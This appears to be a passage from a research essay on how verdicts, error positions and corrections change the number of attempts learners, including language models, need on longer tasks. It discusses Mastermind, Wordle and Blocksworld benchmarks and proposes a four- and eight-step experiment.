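The average number of attempts follows the theory throughout, growing exponentially with length when students receive verdicts and linearly when they receive corrections. The feedback gain rises from 7 points to 67 and then drops to 20, because at 32 steps most students run out of attempts even with corrections. A benchmark with a limit of five attempts could therefore show a rising gain, a falling gain or hardly any change, depending on the lengths its builders chose. A limit of ten would move the peak, but the trend would still depend on those lengths.

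Regret would be a better measure, since it counts every failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't penalise a model for guessing repeatedly until it succeeds. Nie and colleagues reported regret, but all their functions had two variables. Their poems varied in the number of syllables per line, which changes the target but not the number of parts that have to be right. LLF-Bench's poem family would allow a better test, because researchers can set the number of lines.

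### What the student already knows

The 80% in that example represents the student's prior knowledge, which slows the growth in attempts as solutions get longer. For an agent that knows nothing, doubling the solution from four steps to eight multiplies the average number of attempts with verdicts by 10,000. For the student in the table, it multiplies the average by 2.4, and for one that gets each step right 95% of the time, by only 1.2. The growth is still exponential, but with a capable model it would be noticeable only on very long tasks.

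Prior knowledge also makes the kinds of feedback harder to separate. A student that knows enough can use a bare verdict almost as if it gave the error's position, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done on HumanEval Pro. In an extreme case, a student needs no feedback, as when Nie and colleagues' models guessed [0, 0] for functions whose minimum is at that point.

A student's knowledge can also mislead it. The table assumes independent attempts, but the students in Jiang and colleagues' tests kept choosing multiple-choice options that had already been rejected. Such a student can need more attempts than one that guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried.

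Mystery Blocksworld, the block-stacking task with its names disguised, is the closest thing to an experiment on prior knowledge. An ideal agent that knew the rules would find both versions equally hard, but GPT-4 did far worse on the disguised version, and telling it its first error didn't help there. The transfer eluder dimension can't explain these results because the disguise doesn't change the structure of the problem. GPT-4 seems to have needed its everyday knowledge of blocks both to narrow the search and to understand the comments.

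### Games with an adjustable size

Code-breaking games avoid much of this trouble, because prior knowledge helps little with a random code and researchers can make the code as long as they like. In Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs and learns how many pegs are right. The standard game has four positions and six colours, which allows 1,296 codes. *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024) cites a proof by Donald Knuth that five guesses are always enough, so researchers can compare a model's play with an exact standard.

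Mastermind also has two levels of feedback, which *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) defines. Black pegs give the number of correct positions, and white pegs add the number of colours that are present but in the wrong place. The paper proves that when there are as many colours as positions, the number of guesses needed grows only in proportion to the length of the code.

The theory's best-known claim, that explanations have an exponential advantage, depends on an all-or-nothing reward. A count of correct positions is only a score, like the share of correct lines in a haiku, and doesn't show where the mistakes are. But a player guessing a four-digit PIN can use that count to find the code by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the count changes. This takes at most 34 attempts, or 66 for eight digits, slightly fewer than the 37 and 73 for a player who is told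 the position of the first wrong digit. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, every student saw the function's value at each guess, so the theory gives no reason to expect such a large advantage there.

Several studies have given games of this kind to language models:

- Li and colleagues' Mastermind test is the closest match to the theory's prediction, because it varied the number of candidates, but it also varied the reader and not the message.
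- *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) treats a lock with three different digits (720 codes) and the word game Wordle as the same problem at two scales. It plots regret, and for the lock it includes the regret of the best possible strategy. But the game changes along with the size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.
- *ABBEL* (2025) uses a three-character lock and rewards quick solutions. If the limit is ten guesses, a player that succeeds on the fourth gets 0.7 and one that succeeds on the tenth gets 0.1, whereas a success rate would treat them alike.
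- *MastermindEval* (2025) is a Mastermind benchmark that researchers can scale up. It warns that the outcome of a game can't distinguish real reasoning from moves that a model memorised in training.

The Wordle results are also relevant to the comparison between HELiX and ordinary prompting. One agent, running on GPT-4o, repeatedly picked a plausible hypothesis and acted as if it were true. The best of the more conventional agents did not significantly beat it, even when running on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. A good exploration method can apparently make up for a weaker model, so a poor result with plain prompting may be due to the method as much as the feedback.

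### An experiment with four and eight steps

A decisive experiment would vary both the kind of feedback and the length of the solution. The student would search for a hidden sequence of four or eight steps, with ten options for each step. A program would draw a new random sequence of meaningless symbols for every run, so that the student couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Only the complete correct sequence would earn a reward. The program would give accurate feedback of a single kind throughout each run. The student would see its full history and continue until it succeeded.

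The table shows the most attempts a careful agent should need. The last two columns describe a smaller version with three options per step.

| Feedback | 4 steps, 10 options | 8 steps, 10 options | 3 steps, 3 options | 6 steps, 3 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verdict | 10,000 | 100 million | 27 | 729 |
| position of the first mistake | 37 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| correction of the first mistake | 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
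| full solution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The smaller version is useful because all four conditions can be run to completion, whereas nobody could finish the verdict condition with eight steps and ten options. In the smaller version, doubling the number of steps should multiply the worst case for verdicts by 27.

With feedback that gives error positions, and ten options, the average should rise from 19 attempts to 37 when the length doubles. Thirty runs at each length would be enough to measure that increase of 18 with a standard error of about 1.8. A program that used the same feedback perfectly would provide a baseline for each condition. If a model needed 50% more attempts than the program at both lengths, the predicted growth would still hold. If that percentage grew with the length, perhaps because the model lost track of the options it had ruled out, the advantage of richer feedback would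 be smaller than the theory predicts.

Today's leading models might well match the perfect program, since the bookkeeping is simple. That would confirm the arithmetic but be only weak evidence about feedback from people. A harder version could make one comment in ten point to the wrong step, or replace "step three is wrong" with a comment such as "the middle doesn't feel right". The number of extra attempts would then measure how much biased or vague feedback slows learning.
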